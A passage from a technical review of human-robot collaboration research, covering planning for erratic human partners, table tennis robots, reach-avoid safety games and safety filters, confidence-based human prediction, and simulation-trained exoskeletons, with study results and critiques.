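*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) varied the assumed human in a different way and tested the results with more people. It used planning rather than deep reinforcement learning. The planner calculates the robot's policy from a complete description of the task and its probabilities, without a neural network, so the method suits only small problems.

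The task is a computer game on a grid of twelve squares. A person and a robot have to repair two broken devices, and the robot has to service a third. For each repair, the person must fetch a component, and both must then stand at the device and repair it at the same time. The robot does not know which device the person wants to repair first.

You and colleagues met the same chicken-and-egg problem, because a sensible person's actions depend on what the robot will do. They solved it by first pretending that the person controls both players. This gives a value Q(b, a) for every pair of actions, where b is the person's action and a is the robot's. (Q also depends on what the person believes about the state of the game.) They then assume that the person chooses b with probability

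Σ_a exp( Q(b, a) / T ) / Σ_b′ Σ_a exp( Q(b′, a) / T ).

The *temperature* T sets how erratic the person is. When T is near 0, the person chooses only among the best actions. Suppose the person has only two options, one worth a point less than the other. The person chooses the worse one about 3% of the time when T is 0.3 and 12% when T is 0.5. The researchers dropped actions with a probability below 10%, so the robot would prepare for this mistake only when T is 0.5.

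Ten people played eight rounds with each of three robot policies, in random order. They had 30 time steps to finish. The table compares their results with those of simulated people whose T was 0.5.

| T assumed in planning | Success with simulated people | Success with real people | Real people who preferred this robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 16% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 79% | 81% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% | 4 |

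Planning for a nearly perfect person was a mistake. People often forgot to fetch a component and had to go back for it. The first robot's plan did not allow for this, so it got stuck. The other two robots usually recovered and helped finish the job.

The evidence that 0.5 was too erratic is much weaker. You and colleagues write that overly erratic models "might be counterproductive", perhaps because the robot seems indecisive, but say they need more participants to check this. With 80 rounds per robot, 81% and 75% differ by only about five successes. Participants also gave the same spread of answers for both robots when asked who had adapted to whom.

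The 0.5 model may also have been incomplete. More erratic people can do more things, so modelling them takes more internal states, and the researchers limited each simulated person to 600. At 0.5, the models for both repair preferences reached this limit, while at 0.3 only one did. In the tests with simulated people, raising the limit from 200 to 400 and then 600 had increased the 0.5 robot's success from 53% to 83% and then 87%, so a larger model might have helped.

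### Stronger robots and unfamiliar opponents

Cooperative rallies have not obviously become longer since 2022. *HITTER* (Su et al., 2025) reports up to 106 consecutive shots between a person and a humanoid robot, which also has to keep its balance. This should be compared with the earlier arm's longest rally of 150 hits, not its average of 22.

The larger advances are in competitive play, where the opponent looks for shots the robot can't return. D'Ambrosio and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the *i-Sim2Real* team, repeated the loop on a much larger scale. They expanded their collection from 2,600 rally balls to 14,200 in seven rounds over three months, with more than 50 people. They made the robot practise more often with the kinds of ball it returned worst, much as Villin and colleagues give more weight to difficult partners. Performance was still improving when they stopped.

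The robot then played 29 people from outside the research team. It won all its matches against beginners, 55% against intermediate players and none against advanced ones. It always won the first game against beginners and intermediates, but skilled players later found that it struggled with underspin, where the ball rotates backwards. It returned about half of the balls with some underspin and almost none of those with a lot. Fewer than a tenth of its practice balls had been of this kind.

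Ace, a robot arm built by Sony AI, has since reached professional level. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026) reports that in its first published matches, in April 2025, Ace won three of five against elite amateurs and lost both against professionals. Mukai and colleagues report that it played nine professionals in the spring of 2026 and beat eight. By then, its developers had improved the hardware, enlarged the network and added shots from earlier matches to the training data. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) explains that Ace repeats the same loop at a higher level, because it has to play progressively stronger people to collect data on how they play.

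A robot can look better than it is in first encounters, because opponents have had little time to find its weaknesses. But the one professional whom Sony AI lists twice did no better when she came back. Ace won three quarters of their matches on the first day and every match three weeks later. These were internal tests without outside umpires, and one player is not much evidence.

Simulation can also make the incoming balls depend on the robot's own shots, without recordings of people. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two simulated humanoids rally with each other. The robot that learned from these rallies returned more balls in simulated play than one given the same amount of extra practice with preset balls. Training on such rallies avoids the chicken-and-egg problem, but the assumed opponent is another robot with the same body and much the same technique.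 The real robot won all three of its games against a person, 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9, but each was against the same recreational player.

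## Two arms at one table: safety against the actions a model considers likely

When a person and a robot arm reach for objects on the same table, a badly predicted movement can cause a collision. The robot could avoid most collisions by waiting until the person has finished, but then it would get little done. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) proposes a compromise called SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments). The robot prepares for the worst action the person could take among those that are reasonably likely according to a learned model.

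### Reaching a target while avoiding failure

In a *reach-avoid game*, a robot tries to reach a target set of states without passing through a failure set, while a simulated person tries to stop it. The target set contains the states in which the robot has done its job, for example with its hand at a mug. The failure set contains states such as collisions. Real people seldom try to stop the robot, but if it can succeed whatever the simulated person does within the assumed limits, it can also succeed with a real person whose actions stay within those limits.

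Two functions describe the sets. The function l(s) is zero or negative when the robot has reached its target, and could be the distance from its hand to the mug. The function g(s) is positive in a failure, and could be 10 centimetres minus the distance between the two hands. The *value function* V combines them in the Isaacs equation:

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min_a max_b V(s′) } }.

The robot chooses an action a, the person responds with the worst possible action b, and the game moves to state s′. The inner minimum lets the robot succeed now or later, while the outer maximum ensures that a later success doesn't make up for a failure now. If V(s) is zero or negative, the robot can reach its target safely whatever the person does, but if V(s) is positive, the person can prevent this.

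Suppose the robot's hand is 20 centimetres to the left of a mug and the person's hand is 40 centimetres to the right. The robot can move 10 centimetres per step, and the hands collide if they come closer than 10 centimetres. If the person can also move 10 centimetres per step, the robot reaches the mug in two steps while the hands are still at least 20 centimetres apart, so V is not positive. If the person can move 20 centimetres per step, both hands could reach the mug at the same time. Waiting doesn't help, because the person could keep a hand at the mug, so V is positive. Only the behavioural bound differs between the two cases.

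Engineers can take the bound from a safety standard. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses a model from ISO 13855, which assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second. The regions predicted by a learned model had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from the ISO model, which would leave a robot much more room to work. However, the researchers removed all test data in which people moved faster than 2 metres per second, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when somebody does.

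### Turning predictions into a bound

SLIDE also uses a learned model, but its predictions depend on what the robot is about to do. It builds the bound as follows:

1. A network receives the last second of both hands' movements, the positions and types of the objects, and the robot's plan for the next two seconds. It predicts several ways the person might move during the next second, called *modes*, and gives each a probability.
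2. SLIDE discards modes with a probability below ε.
3. Within each remaining mode, it keeps the trajectories with a likelihood of at least δ.
4. The bound for each mode runs from the smallest to the largest action anywhere in these trajectories. The person may take any action within the bound of any remaining mode.

An action here is the torque, or turning force, at each of the arm's joints. The table gives an invented example for one joint, with ε = 0.1.

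| Mode | Probability | Likely torques | Does the robot prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person carries on towards a bottle | 0.70 | −1 to 3 | Yes |
| The person switches to a mug | 0.25 | −4 to 0 | Yes |
| The person jerks the arm back | 0.05 | −10 to −6 | No |

The robot prepares for any torque from −4 to 3. Lowering ε to 0.04 would make it prepare for the jerk as well, so a low ε protects against unlikely intentions. Lowering δ would widen the range within each mode, which protects against unusual ways of carrying out a likely intention. With both at zero, the robot would prepare for every physically possible action.

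In the central equation, p stands for the current prediction, meaning the modes and their probabilities, and B̂ for the resulting bound:

V(s, p) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min_a max_{b ∈ B̂} V(s′, p′) } }.

The simulated person can now choose only from B̂. The state also includes the prediction, which changes to p′ as the encounter continues, so the robot can plan knowing that it will soon learn more about the person. Since B̂ depends on the robot's plan, the robot can also reach for one object to lead the person to another. This influence works within a single encounter, whereas LILI and RILI rely on changes between rounds.

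The state's 39 numbers, 15 of which describe the prediction, are far too many for an exact solution. Pandya and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train three networks together, one to estimate V, one to control the robot and one to control the hostile person. Whenever the hostile person chose an action outside B̂, the program moved the action back inside. Training took 61 hours, compared with about 5 hours for a robot that prepared for every possible action.

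### One thousand simulated encounters

The researchers placed two mugs and two bottles between two simulated arms, each with two joints. The simulated person wanted a different type of object from the robot's, and switched if the robot seemed to be going for the same type. The table shows the results of 1,000 trials with random starting conditions and a 15-second limit.

| What the robot prepares for | Collisions | Trials in which it reached an object | Average time |
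|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no safety method) | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Every physically possible action | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Likely actions, predicted without the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| Likely actions, predicted with the robot's plan (SLIDE) | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 27% faster than the fully cautious robot. It had 19 collisions to the cautious robot's 14, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the speed gain came from including the robot's plan in the predictions, since predictions without it saved only a tenth of a second. Including the plan also narrowed the bound from an average width of about 12.5 to 8, on a scale where 20 covers every possible torque. In one trial, the SLIDE robot went for a blue bottle that the person also wanted, and the person switched to a mug after 1.2 seconds. From the same start, the fully cautious robot kept its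 distance from all the objects at first and finished later.

The fully cautious robot still collided 14 times, although it had prepared for everything the simulated person could do. In the exact game, it would never collide from a state where V is zero or negative. A collision may have been unavoidable from some of the random starting states, but the networks may also have made mistakes. A network only approximates V, so a negative estimate does not prove that a state is safe. SLIDE loses the exact game's guarantee for the same reason, and Pandya and colleagues recommend verifying the learned value function after training.

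They also tested SLIDE with two people who behaved differently from the one in the prediction model's training data. One was stubborn and never changed goal, and the other was contrary and always went for the object the robot seemed to want.

| Simulated person | Collisions | Trials in which the robot reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to avoid the robot's type of object | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
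| Stubborn | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
| Contrary | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

The stubborn person caused no more collisions than the usual one, probably because the bound still covered much of this person's behaviour. Even the usual person kept the same goal most of the time, and only 18% of the data points in a separate test set were at or next to a change of goal. The model's training data therefore included many movements towards an unchanged goal, and the robot prepared for them as long as that mode's probability stayed above ε. In one trial, the robot first tried to make the stubborn person switch, then took another bottle instead.

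The contrary person sometimes did the opposite of what the model predicted, and these movements could fall outside the bound because the model assigned them little probability. Collisions doubled from 19 to 38, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The average time did not increase, so the robot apparently did not become more cautious. Pandya and colleagues report this test only for SLIDE, so it is unclear how much safer the fully cautious robot would have been.

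All the people in these experiments were simulated, including those in the prediction model's training data. Both unusual people differed from the usual one only in how they chose an object, so the experiments did not test what happens when someone flinches, drops something or reaches across the table to catch a falling cup.

### What a guarantee within predicted limits means

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, state the idea behind SLIDE in a form that applies to any AI system interacting with people. Let z be the system's internal representation of the situation, and F the set of representations in which it considers that a failure may have occurred. The safe starting points are

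Ω = { z₀ : ∃π ∀ĥ ∀t ≥ 0, z_t ∉ F }.

In words, there is a policy π that keeps the system out of F at all times, for every human policy ĥ whose actions stay within the predicted limits. The system has to choose π without knowing which ĥ it will face. Villin and colleagues consider the worst partner on a list, whereas here the person can follow any strategy and change it at any moment, as long as each action stays within the predicted limits.

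Designers could use this result in a *safety filter*, which intervenes only when the system proposes an action that is too dangerous. The filter has a cautious fallback policy, a monitor that checks whether the fallback could still keep things safe after the proposed action, and a rule for replacing actions that fail the check. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that, with such a filter, a system that starts in a safe state stays safe whatever its ordinary policy does. In their example, a chatbot helping a child prepare food advises putting a bowl in the microwave, and a filter could change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

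The theorem holds only if people stay within the predicted limits, the monitor correctly judges whether the fallback would work, and the system's model of the world is accurate. It also covers only failures that the system can recognise. A robot that cannot sense how hard it is squeezing somebody's hand could hurt them without entering F. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that, for the foreseeable future, learned components will probably allow only statistical assurances, which leave room for very rare but disastrous events.

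They also suggest that preparing for a large set of plausible actions could help people whose behaviour is uncommon in the training data. This is true if the set is wide enough. But if a learned model defines the set by a likelihood threshold, as in SLIDE, the actions most likely to be left out are the uncommon ones.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) gives an example of how a threshold can exclude a dangerous possibility from consideration. A simulated car approaches someone who may be walking or riding a Segway. It prepares for a pedestrian to move along the road at up to 2 metres per second and a rider at up to 8. If the probability that the person is riding falls below 0.2, the car stops preparing for the higher speeds. The simulated person was trained to cause collisions and learned to move in a way that left the car unsure whether they were walking or riding.

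Hu also addresses how designers can check a learned filter. They choose N random starting points from the states it treats as safe, simulate each encounter and count the failures, k. If

Σ_{i=0..k} C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N encounters, they can be at least 1 − β confident that the failure probability is no more than ε. (This ε is a failure rate, unrelated to SLIDE's threshold.) With 19 failures in 1,000 encounters, for example, the designers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 2.8%.

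If the failure rate is too high, the usual remedy is to shrink the set of states the filter treats as safe. This makes the robot more cautious everywhere, even if the failures occurred only where it had misjudged the person. Hu instead limits both the check and the use of the filter to regions where the robot's judgement of people is expected to be reliable. In the simulated crossing, this certified a much larger safe set. The certificate still applies only to people who behave like the simulated ones.

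### Widening the bound when predictions fail

When a person's actions look irrational under a robot's model of them, the robot can treat this as a sign that the model is wrong and make its predictions more uncertain. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) introduced a method for this in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* and demonstrated it with a quadcopter flying around a person.

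Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, apply the idea to a neural network that predicts a driver's steering and acceleration. If the network predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the car uses

N(μ, Σ/β),

where β is its confidence in the model. At full confidence, β is 1. The lowest value in their experiments was 0.03, which makes the standard deviation almost six times larger. After each observed action, the car updates β with Bayes' rule.

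They tested this on two recorded traffic scenes that the network predicted badly. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the far right lane while the automated car approached at 21 metres per second. With the confidence estimate, the car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped gently. Without it, the car detected the danger at 10 metres. It needed 22 metres to stop even at its maximum braking of 10 metres per second squared, so it entered the intersection and collided.

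This is a good demonstration but weak evidence about how the method would do in general, because the researchers tuned the lowest β by hand to make these two scenes safe. The bound is also narrow, because for each control the car prepares only for the middle 7.5% of the predicted distribution. Even at the lowest confidence, this range covers only about 41% of the distribution the network first predicted. The method partly makes up for this by assuming that the driver could hold the most extreme allowed action for the full three seconds of the prediction.

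*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) limits the driver actions an automated car prepares for, but can widen that limit to include everything the driver could physically do. Its model assumes that drivers either lead or follow when interacting with the car. With simulated drivers who behaved this way at a roundabout, the safety controller's override rate was 4.7, compared with 23.3 for a car that always prepared for every possible action. With a distracted driver who held the controls constant, the rates were almost the same, at 41.7 and 42.1. Neither car collided in these tests. Without the confidence estimate, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters.

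But confidence tracking cannot make a poor model useful. Tian and colleagues also tried a model in which drivers ignore the automated car. Its predictions were wrong whenever drivers reacted to the car, so the car's confidence in the model stayed low, and the car was about as cautious as with no model.

The robot also has to see some unexpected behaviour before its confidence falls. The U-turn started from rest and gave the car several seconds to react. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so at a table the first unexpected movement may cause a collision before the robot can react.

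Pandya and colleagues suggest switching from SLIDE to the fully cautious controller when predictions become unreliable. This works only if the cautious controller still has a safe option. Suppose the hands in the earlier example are 25 centimetres apart and the robot can retreat 10 centimetres per step. The robot is safe if the person moves no faster than that. If the person moves 20 centimetres per step, the gap shrinks to 15 and then 5 centimetres even if the robot retreats at once. A robot that relies on the narrow bound may therefore need to avoid positions where the cautious controller could not keep it safe, and so lose some of the speed it gained.

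The switching rule can adapt. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust it according to how wrong the filter's recent safety estimates have been, which gives a guarantee they describe as soft. In two simulated environments, this led to fewer safety violations than a fixed rule, especially under unfamiliar conditions.

In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) instead vary a safety margin, making it larger when people are harder to predict. In simulated crowds, this reduced collisions while the robot still usually reached its goal. Their guarantee limits the probability of a violation at each time step, so the risk over a whole task grows with the number of steps. If each step is safe with a probability of 99% and the steps are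 independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without a violation is only 37%.

Designers can also choose a fixed margin around the predicted movement, as in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025). In simulation, larger margins led to fewer collisions but longer routes. In an experiment, 24 people walked around a room collecting blocks for a Lego tower while a small drone using the method circled. It came within half a metre of people significantly less often than a drone using an earlier game-theoretic method, and completed at least as many circuits. People also said they felt safer. However, they were busy with their own task and had no reason to test the drone's limits.

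### A human opponent

The most demanding test with a person is a touchdown game. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained a four-legged robot to play it on a field about five metres long. The attacker has to reach a line before time runs out, and the defender has to stop the attacker. The robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

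The Safety to Competence method has two stages. The robot first learns a safety filter by playing against a simulated opponent that tries to make it fail. It then learns to win with the filter switched on, and keeps the same filter in real games. Practising with the filter matters. When the researchers added the filter afterwards to a robot trained in games that ended at the first violation, its win rate in simulated attack–defence games fell from 68% to 46%, and its safety did not improve. This robot kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct.

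Wu and colleagues also prove that a Nash equilibrium of the game with perfect filters is an equilibrium of the original game when both players keep to safe actions. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. The result holds because if a player had a better safe policy, the filter would leave it unchanged, so that player could do better in the filtered game too, which contradicts the equilibrium.

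The theorem does not apply to the games against a person, because the filter was imperfect, training only approximates an equilibrium, and nothing restricted the human opponent to safe actions. The table shows how many of the ten games in each role succeeded and how many had no safety violations.

| How the robot trained | Attacking: touchdowns | Attacking: safe games | Defending: line held | Defending: safe games |
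|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to Competence | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Practice games ended at a violation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Penalty for violations | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Limit on expected violations (CPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Adjustable penalty for violations | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Safety to Competence did best overall, but it led the second method by only one or two games in each column, which could be chance. The CPO robot was perfectly safe as a defender because it wandered across the field without challenging the person. Against Safety to Competence, the person reached an average top speed of 2.1 metres per second when defending and 2.4 when attacking, both above the 2 metres per second assumed for the whole body in the ISO 13855 comparison. The results are encouraging because the person used tactics that the robot had not met in training, but the robot still violated a safety rule in 3 of its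 20 games.

A robot that succeeds against an opponent may not be a good partner. In the touchdown game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so it makes sense to prepare for the opponent's best move. In cooperation, both sides gain by making compatible choices, and a policy that no opponent can exploit may still choose the wrong lever in Hu and colleagues' game. Wu and colleagues' robot learned to feint and turn abruptly, which would make it harder for a person at a shared table to predict the robot and keep out of its way.

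The rules of the game also blame a collision on the player who was moving faster towards the other. That is reasonable in a sport, but a robot working beside a person has to avoid hurting them even when they reach into its path.

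## Exoskeletons trained on simulated bodies and worn by real people

An exoskeleton is strapped to the body and pushes on it at every step, so the wearer can't keep clear of it as a person can with a robot arm at a shared table. Each push changes how the wearer walks, which changes when the next push should come. Engineers often find the right timing by trying many settings on each wearer. Luo, Jiang and colleagues note in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation* (*Nature*, 2024) that this may take more than 30 minutes per person just for walking. They instead trained a hip exoskeleton's controller entirely in simulation and gave it to people without individual tuning.

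### A simulated body that learns to move

The simulated wearer has a skeleton of rigid bones and muscles that pull on them. The force of each muscle is

F = F_max · [ a · f_L(L) · f_v(v) + f_p(L) ],

where F_max is the muscle's strength and a is its activation, from 0 to 1. The functions f_L and f_v adjust the force for the muscle's length L and the speed v at which the length changes, and f_p is the passive pull of a stretched muscle. The simulator then calculates how the muscles, gravity and the exoskeleton move the body.

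Luo and colleagues' model has 208 muscles, is 170 centimetres tall and weighs 72 kilograms. They trained three networks together:

1. The first chooses target angles for the joints. It earns reward for keeping its balance and for copying ten-second recordings of one person walking, running and climbing stairs.
2. The second finds muscle activations that produce these movements with little effort.
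3. The third controls the exoskeleton's two hip motors. It earns reward when the muscles do less work, but also when the person balances and follows the recorded movement, so it gains little by saving effort at the cost of a fall.

The third network receives only the angle and angular velocity of each thigh, now and over the last 0.03 seconds. Real sensors can measure these, so the researchers could copy the network straight into the device. Training took eight hours on one graphics processor.

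Training also used domain randomisation, varying the device's mass, friction and sensor delay between episodes, and the strength of the leg muscles within a set range. A simulated person with 20% less strength needs 25% more activation for the same active force. But the simulated body had a single height and weight, and all its movements came from recordings of one person.

### What the *Nature* study measured

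Eleven able-bodied adults took part, with eight in each activity. The researchers estimated the participants' energy use from their breathing. The table shows the net metabolic rate, which excludes energy used at rest.

| Activity | No exoskeleton (W/kg) | Powered exoskeleton (W/kg) | Average reduction | Range across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1.25 m/s | 2.91 | 2.19 | 24.3% | 19.9% to 30.8% |
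| Running at 2.0 m/s | 8.25 | 7.19 | 13.1% | 7.6% to 20.8% |
| Climbing 65 steps a minute | 5.54 | 4.66 | 15.4% | 8.7% to 25.7% |

Every participant used less energy in every activity they tried. They weighed between 45 and 109 kilograms, so the controller worked for bodies quite unlike the simulated one. But all were aged between 22 and 34, all but two had used an exoskeleton before, and the eight who ran and climbed stairs were all men.

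The controller switches off its assistance if the hips' range of motion differs from the recorded range by more than 50%. PALM, the caregiving robot's method, had no such fallback. The exoskeleton's rule only detects changes in how far the hips move, so it might miss someone who drags a foot while moving the hips fairly normally. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that assistance may become less effective in unfamiliar gaits, and that the controller is not directly applicable to people with impaired gait.

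Park, Song and Kang (2026), in *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation*, criticise the study for not establishing whether the controller reduced effort in simulation or whether the simulated body moved like real people. The study also did not compare the assistance in simulation with that on the real device. Without these checks, it is hard to tell whether people saved energy for the reasons modelled in the simulation. Park and colleagues add that copying recorded movements may make the controller dependent on those movements, which could be a problem for people who walk differently.

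Park and colleagues' own simulated person learned to walk without copying recordings, although its muscle coordination came from human data. It practised at 0.7 to 1.5 metres per second on slopes of up to 5 degrees. When five unimpaired people wore the real device, its pattern of assistance closely matched the simulation uphill (a correlation of 0.98) and less closely on level ground (0.83) and downhill (0.66). Park and colleagues made a comparison that the *Nature* study lacked, but they did not measure the wearers' energy use. In simulation, assistance reduced average muscle activation by only 1.1% on level ground and 3.4% uphill.

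### Teaching the wearer and the device in stages

In the *Nature* study, the simulated person and the exoskeleton learned at the same time. In *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation*, Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) warn that this can be unstable because each keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. They train in four stages, all using PPO.

| Stage | Simulated person | Exoskeleton | Practice steps |
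|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learns to walk at 1.25 m/s by following a reference gait | Absent | 320 million |
| 2 | Learns to walk with the extra weight | Worn but unpowered | 160 million |
| 3 | Stays fixed | Learns when to push, with up to 6 newton-metres at each hip | 1.1 million |
| 4 | Learns to walk with the assistance and can sense its torque | Keeps learning, with up to 25 newton-metres | 66 million |

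From stage 3 onwards, training no longer rewards keeping the hips on the reference gait. Otherwise the exoskeleton could have earned that reward by resisting the hips to hold them on the reference path. Removing the reward also lets the simulated person move their hips differently once the device helps.

In stage 4, the main reward for the exoskeleton at each hip is

0.3 · u · w − 0.15 · u² − 2 · max(0, |u| − 0.8)²,

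where u is the torque as a fraction of the maximum and w is the hip's angular velocity, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The first term rewards pushing in the direction in which the hip is already moving. The second discourages large torques, and the third applies an extra penalty above 80% of the maximum. Taken alone, the formula is highest when u equals w, as long as neither exceeds 0.8. At the top of the scale, where w is 1, the best u is about 0.81. The learned torque peaked at 0.83, so this formula seems to account for much of its size, although other rewards also favoured less hip muscle activity and smoother torque.

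Yuan and colleagues tested the method with some stages left out, but only in simulation. When they skipped stage 3, the exoskeleton learned to do almost nothing, with a peak torque of 0.14. When they stopped after stage 3, it pushed at full torque for most of each stride and reversed abruptly. In simulation, the full method reduced activation by an average of 6.1% across six muscle groups.

### Two ways to measure the energy saved

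The researchers then gave one policy, without retraining it, to eight healthy adults aged 18 to 44 who weighed between 54 and 97 kilograms. Each practised for five minutes with the device unpowered and ten minutes with assistance. They then walked on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second for about six minutes in each condition. At the end of the session, everyone repeated the walks without the device and with it unpowered, so that tiredness would not favour one condition.

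| Condition | Net metabolic rate (W/kg) | Change from no device |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 3.11 | – |
| Device worn, motors off | 3.51 | +13.1% |
| Device worn, motors on | 2.83 | −9.1% |

Turning on the motors reduced the metabolic rate by 19.7% compared with wearing the device unpowered. The reduction compared with wearing no device was smaller, at 9.1%, because the exoskeleton weighs 5.94 kilograms and restricts movement. If walking without it takes 100 units of energy, walking with it unpowered takes about 113, and turning on the motors lowers that by about 22, to about 91. The 9.1% reduction indicates whether the device is worth wearing, because the 19.7% measures only what the controller contributes once somebody has it on.

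Individual savings varied much more when compared with wearing no device (1.8% to 19.5%) than with wearing the unpowered device (15% to 26%). The person who saved least compared with no device also had the largest increase in metabolic rate from wearing the device unpowered, at 21%, and the person who saved most had the smallest, at 4%. Three people saved less than 5% compared with no device, which could be measurement error because the two walks without the device differed by 6.9% on average.

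Luo and colleagues' exoskeleton gave a saving of 24.3% relative to no device, and the comparable figure for Yuan and colleagues' device is 9.1%. Luo and colleagues' exoskeleton weighed 3.2 kilograms, and Yuan and colleagues report that it raised the metabolic rate by only 5.4% when unpowered. By the same arithmetic as above, its motors saved roughly 28% compared with the unpowered device, so its lighter hardware explains only part of the difference. It could also produce 18 newton-metres of torque, whereas Yuan and colleagues limited theirs to about 12 in these tests.

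Yuan and colleagues cite a third study, by Barati and colleagues, in which a simulation-trained controller reduced metabolic rate by 15.2% compared with no device. Neither that study nor the staged-training study replicates the *Nature* result, because the devices and simulations differed. Together, the three results are good evidence that the general approach can save healthy people energy, though Xianlian Zhou co-wrote both the *Nature* study and the staged-training study.

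It is less clear that training in stages made the controller effective. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2026) describes another simulation-trained controller for the same device, also tested with eight healthy adults. That controller reduced metabolic rate by 18.3% compared with the unpowered device. The difference from 19.7% was not statistically significant, although a test with eight people could have missed a moderate difference. Both controllers reached the same torque limit, so the hardware may have determined much of the benefit.

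### Other speeds, terrains and movements

Yuan and colleagues trained their controller for level walking at a single speed, then tried it in other conditions. Four of the eight participants walked at 0.76, 1.25 and 1.74 metres per second. One participant also completed an outdoor circuit with ramps and stairs in both directions. The assistance stayed smooth, and nobody had to intervene.

In these tests the researchers measured mechanical power instead of energy use. At least 96% of the power went into moving the hip in the direction it was already going. This shows that the controller kept working as intended, but is weak evidence that it helped the wearer. The training reward favoured this result, and a device that pushed the hip further than the person wanted would also score well. In the treadmill study, the hips' range of motion grew from 44 to 62 degrees with assistance. Yuan and colleagues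 interpret the change as a sign that people adapted to the device. They didn't measure the knees or ankles, so it is unclear how the rest of the leg adjusted.

An increase of 41% is also close to the 50% at which Luo and colleagues' controller switches off. Such a limit has to allow for changes that the exoskeleton itself causes.

The same group trained on a wider range of movements in *UniExo* (Yuan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), which used 81 minutes of recordings to teach a simulated person to walk, turn, run, walk backwards and switch between these. The exoskeleton's network first learned to predict the turning force that the person's muscles produce at the hip, then continued learning together with the person. In simulation, this continued learning raised the share of the exoskeleton's work that assisted the hip's movement from 83% to 94% in walking and from 57% to 82% in walking backwards.

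The researchers also varied the hip movements that the network received, including their timing and size. One variation imitated a brief jump in velocity that they had seen in the thigh sensor's readings from real wearers. Like the table tennis researchers, they used experience with real people to correct the simulation.

Six people wore the device on a treadmill at speeds from 0.76 to 2.25 metres per second, and one of them also completed a route with all four movements. The assistance changed smoothly between movements without anyone telling the controller what the person was doing. Again, the researchers did not measure energy use.

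### A simulated person who reacts but does not adapt

An ankle exoskeleton for standing balance has to respond to a sudden disturbance instead of a regular stride. Tagliaferri and Kang (2026), in *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation*, recorded one person standing on a treadmill that jerked backwards by 2 to 20 centimetres. They used 24 five-second recordings and left out any in which the person took a step or used their arms. They trained a simulated person to reproduce these recoveries, then froze its policy.

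The exoskeleton trained with this fixed partner. It received the angular velocities of the shins and feet over the last 200 milliseconds, along with its own recent torques. It lost reward when the person stepped, or when their centre of mass moved too far or too fast.

The simulated person could react to the device within a trial, because its muscles responded to the body's changing position. But it could not learn across trials to expect help and rely on it. In the notation of the first section, its policy h was fixed. A real wearer might learn to rely on the help, or might tense up in anticipation.

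Five healthy adults then wore the exoskeleton, crossed their arms and tried to stay upright without stepping. The researchers measured the treadmill movement at which each person failed half the time. With assistance, this movement was 11.8% (2.8 centimetres) larger on average. The simulation had predicted an increase of only 4%, so a simulation can produce a useful controller without accurately predicting its benefit. The real device also started pushing earlier than the simulated one and reached a slightly higher torque.

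Participants who normally kept their balance mostly with their ankles improved more than those who relied more on their hips. This is plausible because an ankle device adds to a movement the first group already makes, but five people are too few to establish it. Lighter participants also improved more. The maximum torque was 16 newton-metres for everyone, which is 0.32 newton-metres per kilogram for a 50-kilogram person and 0.23 for a 70-kilogram person. Park and colleagues avoided this difference by scaling their hip device's torque to the wearer's weight.

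Tagliaferri and Kang recommend training with simulated people who vary in size and balance strategy and can adapt to the device. In staged training, however, the simulated person adapts over millions of steps and reaches one way of walking with the device, whereas the real participants had 15 minutes of practice and may each have adapted differently. Unlike RILI, which keeps learning about a partner who changes strategy, the finished controllers do not, so any further adaptation is left to the wearer.

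### The limits each study assumed

| Study | Movements in training | Simulated body | Can the simulated person adapt? | Real wearers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
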